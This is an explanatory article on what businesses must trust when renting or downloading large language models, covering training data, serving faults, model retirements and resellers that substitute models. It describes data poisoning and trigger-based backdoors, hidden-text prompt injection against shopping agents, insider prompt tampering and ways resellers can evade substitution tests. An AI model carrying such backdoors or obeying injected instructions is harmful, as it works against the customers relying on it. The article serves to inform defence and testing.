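# What a business trusts when it uses a hosted AI model or downloads open weights

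## What a business relies on when it rents or downloads a model

A large language model produces text by using billions or trillions of numbers, called *weights*, to process its input. The weights are set during training and determine how the model responds. Few businesses train such a model from scratch. Many rent a *hosted model*, which runs on someone else's servers, and use it over the internet without ever receiving the weights. Others download an *open-weight model*, whose weights are available to anyone, usually without the training data. A smaller number of models are *fully open*, which means they come with their weights, training data and training code.

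Whether a business rents a model or downloads one, it relies on other people's claims about what data the model was trained on, who could have tampered with it, and whether the model it is using is the one it chose. It can check some of these claims, but fewer than a buyer of ordinary software would expect.

Suppose a retailer wants a model for customer support. The model will read names and addresses and explain the returns policy, and the retailer may eventually let it issue refunds. The retailer is considering Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Moonshot's most capable open-weight model. The retailer could rent it from Moonshot, rent it from another provider or run it on its own machines.

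### From the training data to the server

The developer starts by collecting text and images. *Training-data provenance* means where that material came from, who could alter it and what rights the developer had to use it. The retailer will learn very little about this. NVIDIA's description of Kimi K3, the model Moonshot used to make K3.1 Pro, lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as "Undisclosed". NVIDIA says Moonshot's documentation omits these details.

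The retailer would hardly be better off with an American hosted model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has one paragraph on training data, which describes a "proprietary mix" of material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of large AI developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The 2025 edition also added indicators and companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported a score of 95 for IBM, which suggests that other commercial developers could disclose more.

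The retailer can question the model, but a model's behaviour is poor evidence about its training data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had removed hacking data before releasing the weights. A tester could establish that the model is bad at hacking, but would have to take Moonshot's word on whether the reason is missing data or later training to refuse.

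Next, developers train the model on a huge general collection of material, then on a smaller, chosen set. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, which a customer who has the weights can also do. *Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another. A model's *lineage* is the set of earlier models it was fine-tuned, merged or distilled from. Part of Kimi's lineage is public. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. K3.1 Pro may have inherited any flaws in K3.

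Training also exposes a model to *data poisoning*, which means placing material in the training data to change how the model behaves. One possible result is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A support model with a backdoor could handle ten thousand complaints correctly but approve any refund request that contained a certain odd phrase. A trial run would miss the backdoor unless a tester happened to type that phrase.

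The developer then stores the finished weights as very large files. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), which take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, the format NVIDIA reports. Somebody with access to the storage could alter the files. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, New Zealand's NCSC and cyber agencies from seven other countries advise buyers to ask vendors how they prevent malicious changes to a model, but the retailer has no way of checking the answer.

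A developer that only rents out its model can keep the weights under its own control. Moonshot instead released its weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A downloader can compute a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash that the developer publishes. A *signature* is cryptographic evidence that the holder of a given key or identity approved a given file. Both help a customer detect changes made to the file after publication. As New Zealand's NCSC points out, such checks verify a file against its source and miss any change that someone made before publication. A model that was poisoned before publication can therefore still have a valid signature.

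Finally, someone loads the weights onto a server and opens an *endpoint*, the internet address and model name to which customers send requests. The name refers to a service, and the weights are only part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, have identical weights, but Anthropic puts stricter safeguards around Fable. An operator could also change the weights and keep the same name. The retailer sees only the answers and has to infer the rest, unless the operator supplies an *attestation*, a signed statement, often from secure hardware, of which software or model ran.

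### Four arrangements for the same support desk

| Arrangement | Who runs the server | What the retailer can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own hosted model | The developer | Answers only | Data, training, storage, and which weights answer |
| Open weights through a reseller | The reseller | Answers, against those from a copy of the public weights | Data, training and storage, and the reseller's honesty about what it runs |
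| Open weights in-house | The retailer | File hashes, answers, the weights themselves | Data, training, and storage before release |
| Fully open model in-house | The retailer | All of that, plus the published data and code | That this data and this code produced these weights |

A *reseller* is a company other than the developer that sells access to a model. A business that rents from one has another company to trust. But because the weights of an open model are public, a suspicious customer can rent another machine for an hour, run the published weights on it and compare the outputs. Only the developer can do this with a closed model.

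If the retailer runs the model in-house, it knows which weights it is using. It also keeps customers' messages inside the company, which the law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, calls a main advantage of open-weight models. By Cooley's account, the retailer also takes over access control, monitoring, content safeguards and the repair of vulnerabilities, and it may have no supplier to indemnify it if the model's output infringes a copyright or harms someone. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a Dell XE9780 server with NVIDIA B300 chips as the compatible machine, which is a lot of hardware for handling returns. Many firms in this position will use a smaller model or a reseller.

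Kimi does not fit the last row of the table because Moonshot does not release its training data. The retailer would have to switch to a model like OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, or the Swiss Apertus 1.5. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) classes both as fully transparent. The retailer could then, for example, search the training data for a benchmark's questions to find out whether the developer had trained the model on the test. But transparency in this class is not always complete. NVIDIA withholds some of the data for Nemotron 3, which is also in the class, because it lacks the rights to redistribute it. Developers of such models also often train them on text written by a less open model, and Zingg and colleagues note that a model can inherit traits from the model it learns from.

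Many retailers will never choose a model, because they will buy a finished support product. One such product, Intercom's Fin, handles more than two million customer conversations a week. Intercom launched its own model for Fin, Apex 1.0, in March 2026. VentureBeat reported that Intercom had built it on an open-weight model and declined to name which one, partly because it planned to switch. Intercom tells customers that it trains and hosts its Fin models in its infrastructure on Amazon's cloud. A retailer using Fin therefore knows where the model runs and who last trained it, but not who developed the original model.

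### Who might interfere

Zingg, Florian Tramèr, Martin Vechev and Srdjan Čapkun, all at ETH Zurich, sort the possible attackers by what they can reach.

The malicious user can affect the model only through its inputs. They may coax it into answers it should refuse, or plant instructions in material it will read on someone else's behalf. Zingg and colleagues give the example of a vendor who hides text on a product page so that shopping agents buy the more expensive item. For the retailer, the malicious user could be a customer with a cleverly worded refund claim. Open weights increase the risk because the customer can download the same model, inspect it and practise attacks on it. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that attacks designed with access to the weights can beat the best attacks designed without it.

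An outside attacker with no access to the developer's systems can still poison a model in two ways. They can post material on websites where developers often collect training data, without knowing whether or when anyone will collect it. They can also poison the weights of a popular model and offer the altered copy on a page that looks like the genuine one. Users can detect the altered copy by comparing its hash with the genuine model's, though not every user will know to do this.

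The next threat is an insider, an employee of the developer with access to data, code or weights. The organisation itself is honest, and the insider must get past its code reviews, data audits and pre-release tests. Zingg and colleagues imagine an engineer who secretly adds training examples that make the model write insecure code more often. In this case it makes no difference whether the retailer rents or downloads the model, because the tampering happens before it does either.

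The dishonest developer controls everything and wants to release a model that passes audits while working against its users, such as an agent that secretly sends their data to the developer. If a customer downloads the model and runs its own copy, the developer cannot swap the model later, but could already have built harmful behavior into that copy.

The reseller doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it has the same power as a dishonest developer over what the server runs, but none over how the model was made. A firm that rents open weights therefore has to worry about the reseller as a fifth party.

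### Why weights are not like source code

Zingg and colleagues compare the trust that open models and open-source software require of their users, and they think the analogy between the two fails. Much of the goodwill towards open models comes from that analogy, because anyone can read open-source code and many people find its bugs.

With a closed model, the user must trust the developer on everything, including that the endpoint serves the advertised model, that the training was safe, that nobody inserted a malicious capability, and that updates will not change the model's behaviour. With a fully open model, the user must still trust that the published data and code produced the published weights, and that the data contains no hidden backdoor. If closed models helped to make the data, the user must also place some trust in their developers. Open-source software requires little trust in principle,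 provided that the code is well written, enough people review it and anyone can rebuild it. In practice, users must still place some trust in its dependencies, build tools and reviewers.

A programmer can open the code of a refund system and find the line that sends claims above a certain sum to a manager, but the weights of a support model contain no such line. Whatever the model has learned about refunds is spread over an enormous number of values, and nobody can yet read them and reliably predict what the model will do. Semgrep, in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), adds that even a program without its source code is easier to deal with, since an analyst can take the compiled file apart and work out what it does. Semgrep sells security tools and so has an interest in raising alarm, but it agrees with the Zurich researchers on this point. Reading the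 training data instead doesn't help much, because there is too much of it to inspect in depth.

Anyone can compile published source code at little cost and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program they received. To check a model this way, the retailer would have to repeat the training at enormous expense, and would almost certainly get different weights even with the same data and code. Researchers have made checkable training work for a small model, OPEN-1B. Joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC recommends "reproducible builds" for models, in which the developer releases components and instructions, and users build the model and verify it with a checksum. The guidance covers all kinds of machine learning, and this advice may be sensible for a small fraud classifier, but the retailer can't follow it for a model like Kimi.

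A flawed model is also harder to repair than other software, where most patches change a few lines. Quick remedies such as fine-tuning are unreliable and sometimes only teach the model to hide the problem better, according to Zingg and colleagues, and the certain remedy is to train it again. The developer of a hosted model can at least withdraw a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reverted an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found it excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

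Zingg and colleagues argue that openness does not remove the need to trust the developer, though it could still reduce that need. By their own comparison, someone who wants to cheat with a fully open model must do everything a closed developer would and also hide the evidence in data, code and weights that anybody may examine. They doubt that this deters much while detection is so weak, which seems right for a careful attacker but less so for a careless one.

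### Theoretical and practical risks

It matters which of these attacks have happened. A *theoretical risk* is one that a proof or laboratory experiment supports, but that has no known case in the models, files or services businesses use. A *practical risk* has at least one documented case in them.

Malicious code inside model files is a practical risk. New Zealand's NCSC cites 2025 research in which such files kept appearing on popular sharing platforms without triggering security checks. The risk of an undetectable backdoor is more theoretical. A mathematical proof shows that someone could plant a backdoor that nobody can detect, even with full access to the model.

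The risk of poisoning is harder to assess. The same guidance states that adversaries are already poisoning AI training data, and refers to research that found several organisations among the victims, but it does not name the organisations or the models. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. Both statements can be true, because a poisoned web page may never enter a training set, or may enter one without changing the model. On this evidence, a deliberately poisoned mainstream model is still a theoretical risk. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because the tools for detecting them are unreliable.

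## The official hosted model: what can change behind the same name

Suppose the retailer rents a model directly from its developer. The retailer's software sends each shopper's message to an endpoint, along with a model name such as "Sonnet 4". The developer decides which weights run under that name and controls several other things that affect the answer.

Numerical precision, routing, effort and the system prompt can all change behind the same model name. *Numerical precision* is the number of bits a server uses for each number in its arithmetic. Using fewer bits makes the model cheaper and faster to run, but the extra rounding can change which word it picks. *Routing* assigns each request to one of many groups of servers. Many models also have an *effort* setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that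 the model reads before the user's message. A retailer that connects its own software through the developer's API (the interface for programs) can write its own system prompt, but in a finished product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, the developer writes it.

The retailer can't see most of this. Outsiders know about such changes mainly because developers have explained them after something went wrong.

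### Anthropic's serving faults, August–September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and customers can reach it through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality across all of these. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs that kept it from meeting that aim.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests for Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Users who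 had landed on a wrong server were likely to stay there for follow-up messages. On other platforms, the share of requests affected was lower, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

The second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic installed a bad configuration on servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

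The third fault came from a mismatch in numerical precision. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks at random from the likelier ones. Anthropic's models did this calculation in 16 bits, but the software that translates programs for the TPUs converted some steps to 32 bits. The most probable token could therefore differ from one step to another, and it sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had worked around one form of the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 its engineers believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests.

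Users began complaining in early August. At first Anthropic could not tell their complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. It corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after that bug appeared, and finished the rollout on its own platforms and Vertex AI on September 16. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also slowed the repair by limiting which conversations its engineers could read, though the retailer would presumably want those rules because they protect its shoppers' addresses.

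The second and third bugs were in the software that runs the model and did not change its weights. This fits Anthropic's policy, as Willison describes it in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, of not changing a released model's weights without changing the version number. It is less clear whether the routing error fits that policy. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the long-context servers ran a model with somewhat different training, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. If Kellogg is right, some customers who asked for Sonnet 4 accidentally got answers from a model with different weights for a month.

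Some customers noticed these faults before Anthropic did. But an individual customer would have struggled to prove anything, because the next customer might have been getting good answers. The notice that Willison quotes gave the start and end of the Opus 4.1 problem, a period of 56.5 hours, so a retailer could have rechecked the refunds from those hours.

### Claude Code, March–April 2026

Six months later, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights stayed the same.

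On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product and reversed it on April 7, after users said they preferred the smarter setting. On March 26 it tried to save time and money by deleting Claude's old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn instead of doing it once, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

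The last change, made on April 16, was a system prompt instruction for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. When Anthropic later tested the prompt line by line on a wider set of evaluations, it found a 3% drop on one of them and removed the instruction on April 20.

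Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so a retailer whose own support software called the API would have been safe, but not one whose programmers used Claude Code to maintain its website. Claude Code customers could notice the decline, and one of them, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, measured it. *Mystery solved* (2026) reported that she published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls, though few firms keep records on that scale.

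Even Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the root cause of the deletion bug. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One of Anthropic's remedies was to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code.

### xAI's retired model names, May 2026

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the model itself. On May 15, 2026 it retired eight names from its API but kept them working. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* lists what each name now leads to:

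| Name in the customer's software | What answers after May 15 |
|---|---|
| Three older reasoning models, including grok-4-0709 | Grok 4.3 at low effort |
| Two older non-reasoning models, and grok-3 | Grok 4.3 with reasoning effort set to "none" |
| grok-code-fast-1 | grok-build-0.1 |
| grok-imagine-image-pro | grok-imagine-image-quality |

A support desk that the retailer had tested on Grok 3 would have kept running that afternoon, but on Grok 4.3 and without an error message. xAI charges Grok 4.3's price for that model and warned customers that their costs could rise unexpectedly. The retailer could have learned of the switch from the documentation or, later, from its bill.

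*LLM providers are retiring models faster than you can migrate* (2026) reports that xAI gave only nine days' notice, and that its first email said requests to the old names would "no longer work". xAI's documentation is also slightly inconsistent. One sentence says requests to every retired name on the list go to Grok 4.3, but the table makes exceptions for the coding and image models. xAI last updated the documentation on May 20, five days after the switch.

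Other companies that offered the same models handled the retirement differently. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gave cloud customers until August 15 to move off the model before losing access. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) told users of its coding assistant that GitHub was moving up its own removal date because of xAI's decision. The University of Texas at Dallas's *CometAI Deprecated Model List* warns that a program asking the university's AI service for a removed model will get an error.

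An error would stop the retailer's support desk, but somebody would notice within minutes. A redirect would keep the desk running on a model that nobody at the firm has tested. The redirect is probably better if the desk only explains the returns policy, but probably worse if it can issue refunds.

### The edit to Grok's prompt, May 2025

A year earlier, on May 14, 2025, the Grok bot on the social network X kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply, to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

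xAI blamed the prompt alone, so there is no reason to think the weights changed. Anyone could notice, because the instruction was so clumsy. If the same person had told Grok to speak a little more warmly of one brand of running shoe, the edit might have lasted for months.

This resembles the insider attack that Zingg and colleagues describe. xAI said that somebody had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks on what its employees could change. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February. An insider's edit to a live service is therefore a practical risk. However, xAI's statement refers only to the bot on X and gives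 no sign that the edit reached businesses using the API.

xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reported. This helps people who want to know what the company intends Grok to do. It doesn't let them check that the bot is running the published text.

### What versions, notices, contracts and audits cover

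The usual advice is to *pin* the model, which means requesting a specific version. Some names are designed to point to different versions over time. OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest" was one of these, and *LLM providers are retiring models faster than you can migrate* says the company removed it from its API in February 2026. A dated name normally comes with a promise that the weights won't change.

Pinning a model version is worth doing, but it offers less protection than it seems to. It would not have protected a Sonnet 4 customer in August 2025, because the faults were in the servers and the routing. It also works only as long as the developer keeps the model. The "0709" in grok-4-0709 looks like a date, but xAI redirected that name along with the rest. After May 15, customers could no longer call the old model from xAI to compare its behaviour with the new one's. Gupta (2026), in *Grok 3 (retired)*,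 found that xAI had also withdrawn Grok 3's documentation page.

A retirement notice includes a date and usually a suggested replacement. The retailer can't tell from the notice whether the new model will apply its refund rules as the old one did. The retailer has to find that out itself, and nine days is not much time.

Contracts tend to cover data handling, availability and copyright rather than changes in a model's behaviour. Gupta reports that xAI offers an agreement on request for customers with American health records, and that under its data processing terms, personal information is processed in the United States. A service contract may also promise that the endpoint will be available for some percentage of the time, but Anthropic's bugs in August 2025 might not have counted as downtime, because its servers kept responding throughout the month. An indemnity against copyright claims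 would not help with a change in behaviour either. A retailer with enough bargaining power could ask for a minimum notice period, an error instead of a redirect, and, after any fault, its dates and a list of affected requests. A small retailer will probably have to accept the standard terms.

Security audits are more relevant. According to Gupta, xAI says it complies with SOC 2 Type 2. In this type of audit, an independent auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Those controls can include limits on who may change a live system, the kind of control that failed at xAI in 2025. A good report makes such failures less likely. But it is an opinion about procedures during a past period, and it does not establish which weights produced the answer a shopper received on a given day.

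### Who guards the weights

All these promises depend on the developer having kept the weights safe. Two incidents in the autumn of 2026 tested how well Anthropic and OpenAI protect their secrets.

On October 26, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was working under Anthropic's authorised programme for outside testers. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, HR and IT. By Cathedral's account, they reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

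Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems. It said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that it had shut off Cathedral's access the day its monitoring flagged the activity. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum.

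On September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

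OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). This is more guarded than Anthropic's flat denial, and customers have no way to check either statement.

The retailer should distinguish theft of the weights from tampering with them. A thief who copied the weights would leave the support desk's answers unchanged but could study the copy to design better attacks, while someone who altered the weights could change the answers. Neither incident is known to have involved stolen or altered weights. People can also misuse a hosted model without having its weights. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that reached a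 restricted Claude model by guessing its online location, partly from the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models.

### How a customer can test for change

The retailer can at least find out when its support desk starts to behave differently, using what programmers call *regression testing*. It writes, say, 500 customer messages and decides whether the correct response to each is to refund, refuse, or pass to a human. It keeps its own prompt unchanged and sets the effort level explicitly, so that a new default cannot change that level. It runs the whole set when it first adopts the model, records the score, and repeats the test every night.

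A fixed set of test questions has one clear advantage over an audit of everyday work like Laurenzo's, because the questions stay the same while everyday tasks may get harder from one month to the next.

The score can vary between runs even if the model hasn't changed, because the model picks its words partly at random. Suppose it gets 450 of the 500 messages right, or 90%. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, the standard error of the score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. For the difference between two such runs, it is about 1.9 points. The retailer should therefore not treat a change of less than about four points as good evidence that the model has changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87%, it would need roughly 1,800 messages in each run. These figures are somewhat pessimistic, since using the same questions in both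 runs removes some of the variation, and asking each one several times would reduce it further.

Anthropic's routing error shows how much such a test could miss. At the initial rate of 0.8%, about four of the 500 messages would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by less than a point. In the worst hour, about 80 messages would have been misrouted. If a quarter of those answers had changed from right to wrong, the score would have dropped by four points, which is barely enough to notice, and only if the test ran in that hour. Sticky routing makes the result even more erratic, because a whole run might go to the right servers or to the wrong ones.

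A large drop is easier to see but still hard to explain. If the score falls to 80% overnight, the retailer can first check whether its own prompt or software has changed. If neither has, the developer may have replaced the weights, reduced their precision, misrouted requests or introduced a bug, and any of these could produce the same wrong refunds.

Running the same test on another platform can narrow the possibilities. The second and third bugs of August 2025 didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI, so a customer who compared either one with Anthropic's own API might have seen different results and suspected the servers. But different weights on one platform would also produce different results. Statistical tests for a substituted model work best with a trusted copy for comparison, which the customer of a closed model doesn't have, and an attestation would need the developer's cooperation.

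The retailer can send refund decisions back to its staff and pass the failed examples to the developer before it knows the cause. Anthropic says users made it possible to find and fix the 2026 faults in Claude Code by sending feedback or posting specific, reproducible examples.

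## Resellers that serve a different model from the one advertised

A retailer that rents a particular model from a reseller receives only text, so it can't see directly which model produced the answers. The reseller pays for the computing, so it earns more on each answer if it uses a model that is cheaper to run.

The price difference between models can be very large. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists March 2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, and 5 cents and 10 cents for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. If each message to a support desk takes 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, a million messages would cost the reseller about $10,000 with Opus and $70 with Qwen. If the reseller sent only one message in ten to Qwen, it would still save nearly $1,000, and the retailer would get Opus for the other nine.

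A reseller that runs open weights on its own machines can also compress them, for instance from 16 bits per weight to 4, which cuts the memory they need by three quarters. The compressed model keeps most of the original's abilities, so compression is harder to notice than a swap to a different model. Kimi K3's weights are already in a 4-bit format, so its resellers have less to gain from compressing them.

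A company may substitute a model without intending to cheat the customer. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company may reroute requests to another version of a model when the requested one is overloaded.

### How often resellers do it

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity, sold access to four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 endpoints whose answers differed from those of Meta's public weights at both full and 16-bit precision. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four. Only two companies disclosed any technique that could change the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. Liang co-founded that company, though the researchers say they did not share the work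 with any of the nine companies before publication.

A flag in this study means that the answers differ, which can happen even when the reseller serves the right model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's copy as GPT-3.5 Turbo is, but the printed examples suggest that Perplexity ran the right weights at a lower *temperature*, which makes a model's choice of words less random. The researchers asked for several continuations of the same passage about a book of interviews. The three they print from Perplexity all give St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year, while Meta's weights gave varied answers. The researchers had requested a temperature of 1, but an endpoint can ignore such a request.

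Unofficial sellers look much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", services that sell closed models such as GPT-5 in countries the developer doesn't serve, using the seller's own credentials and without documenting where the requests go. The researchers found 17 of them by searching code published with research papers, and found 187 papers that had used them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

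The researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services using LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the tool's result did not match the advertised model. When the researchers tried the tool on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, so false alarms would account for about one of the 11.

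Some of the 11 endpoints fit the profit motive. One service's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, and on two services GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The answers from those two services were not very close to GLM's either, so the tool may only have picked the nearest model in its reference set. Four other endpoints matched a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would be unlikely to save money.

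Ordinary benchmarks can miss a swap. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93% on a set of PhD-level science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. A large gap appeared only on competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%. Fingerprinting can also miss problems. The fingerprinting tool LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the model's score on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own API to about 37% on those services. The researchers could not determine why.

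BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports a much lower figure. BazaarLink sells access to models itself, so it has a stake in how honest the market looks. Between 12 and 25 April 2026, it ran 625 tests on 171 endpoints. Ten endpoints (6%) showed at least one sign of substitution. Of the 149 endpoints with enough data to check for a persistent signal, two (1.3%) had one. BazaarLink ran fewer than four tests per endpoint on average, which left few chances to see a signal twice. Its public summary doesn't name the endpoints.

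These rates differ largely because the researchers sampled different sellers and counted different things. Gao and colleagues tested established companies that host open weights and counted any detectable change in the answers. Zhang and colleagues tested three services from the least accountable part of the market and counted answers that looked like another model's. BazaarLink tested a broader set of resale endpoints and combined several kinds of evidence before classifying one as suspicious. None of the three used a random sample of the resellers that businesses use, so the share that cheat is unknown.

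Price may be a better guide than any of these averages. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude models, which were the most expensive in the sample, and none claimed to be GPT-5.4. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 in both a low-priced and an upgraded tier. The researchers flagged the low-priced tier on five of them and the upgraded tier on one. A steep discount on Claude therefore gives a retailer reason to doubt that the reseller is serving the advertised model.

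Businesses that buy from unofficial sellers therefore face a practical risk of being served a different model, although answers alone cannot prove which weights produced them. The evidence on the large cloud companies shows altered answers, but it doesn't show that they served a different model.

### How a test compares two sets of answers

Even the right model rarely gives the same long answer twice, so a tester has to compare sets of answers. For each of about 25 prompts, Gao and colleagues collect an average of ten answers from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the suspect endpoint. They score any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where their characters match.

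Call the trusted answers P and the suspect answers Q, and let s(P, Q) be the average score when one answer comes from each set. The test computes

D = s(P, P) + s(Q, Q) − 2 × s(P, Q).

D is close to zero if the same model produced both sets, because answers then resemble each other as much across the sets as within them. D grows if a different model produced Q, since answers then match less often across the sets. To set a threshold for D, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets, recompute D, and repeat this many times. The test flags the endpoint if the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

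In simulations, this method detected compressed and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. But Cai and colleagues found that it succeeded less than 20% of the time against 8-bit versions of three small models. It did no better than chance on two larger Llama models when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either, because it can usually give only its family name, and a reseller can use a system prompt to make it claim another.

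The test can also raise false alarms, because it checks whether two distributions are identical, and an honest reseller's distribution often differs from the reference. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons: resellers choose different temperatures, cut off unlikely words at different points, penalise repetition or add a default system prompt, and they seldom document any of it. A reseller that added "be concise" to every request could serve the genuine Kimi and still get answers that differ from Moonshot's at almost every position.

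Even a trivial system prompt can cause a false alarm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, gave five unchanged models a system prompt of a single space, and the test from Gao and colleagues rejected three of them. Across that prompt and two longer ones, the test gave 10 false alarms in 15 trials. Wang and colleagues also scanned 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and found that 44% did not follow the model's official prompt format. So some of the 11 Llama endpoints that failed in 2024 may have been running the right weights.

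### How many requests a partial swap takes to find

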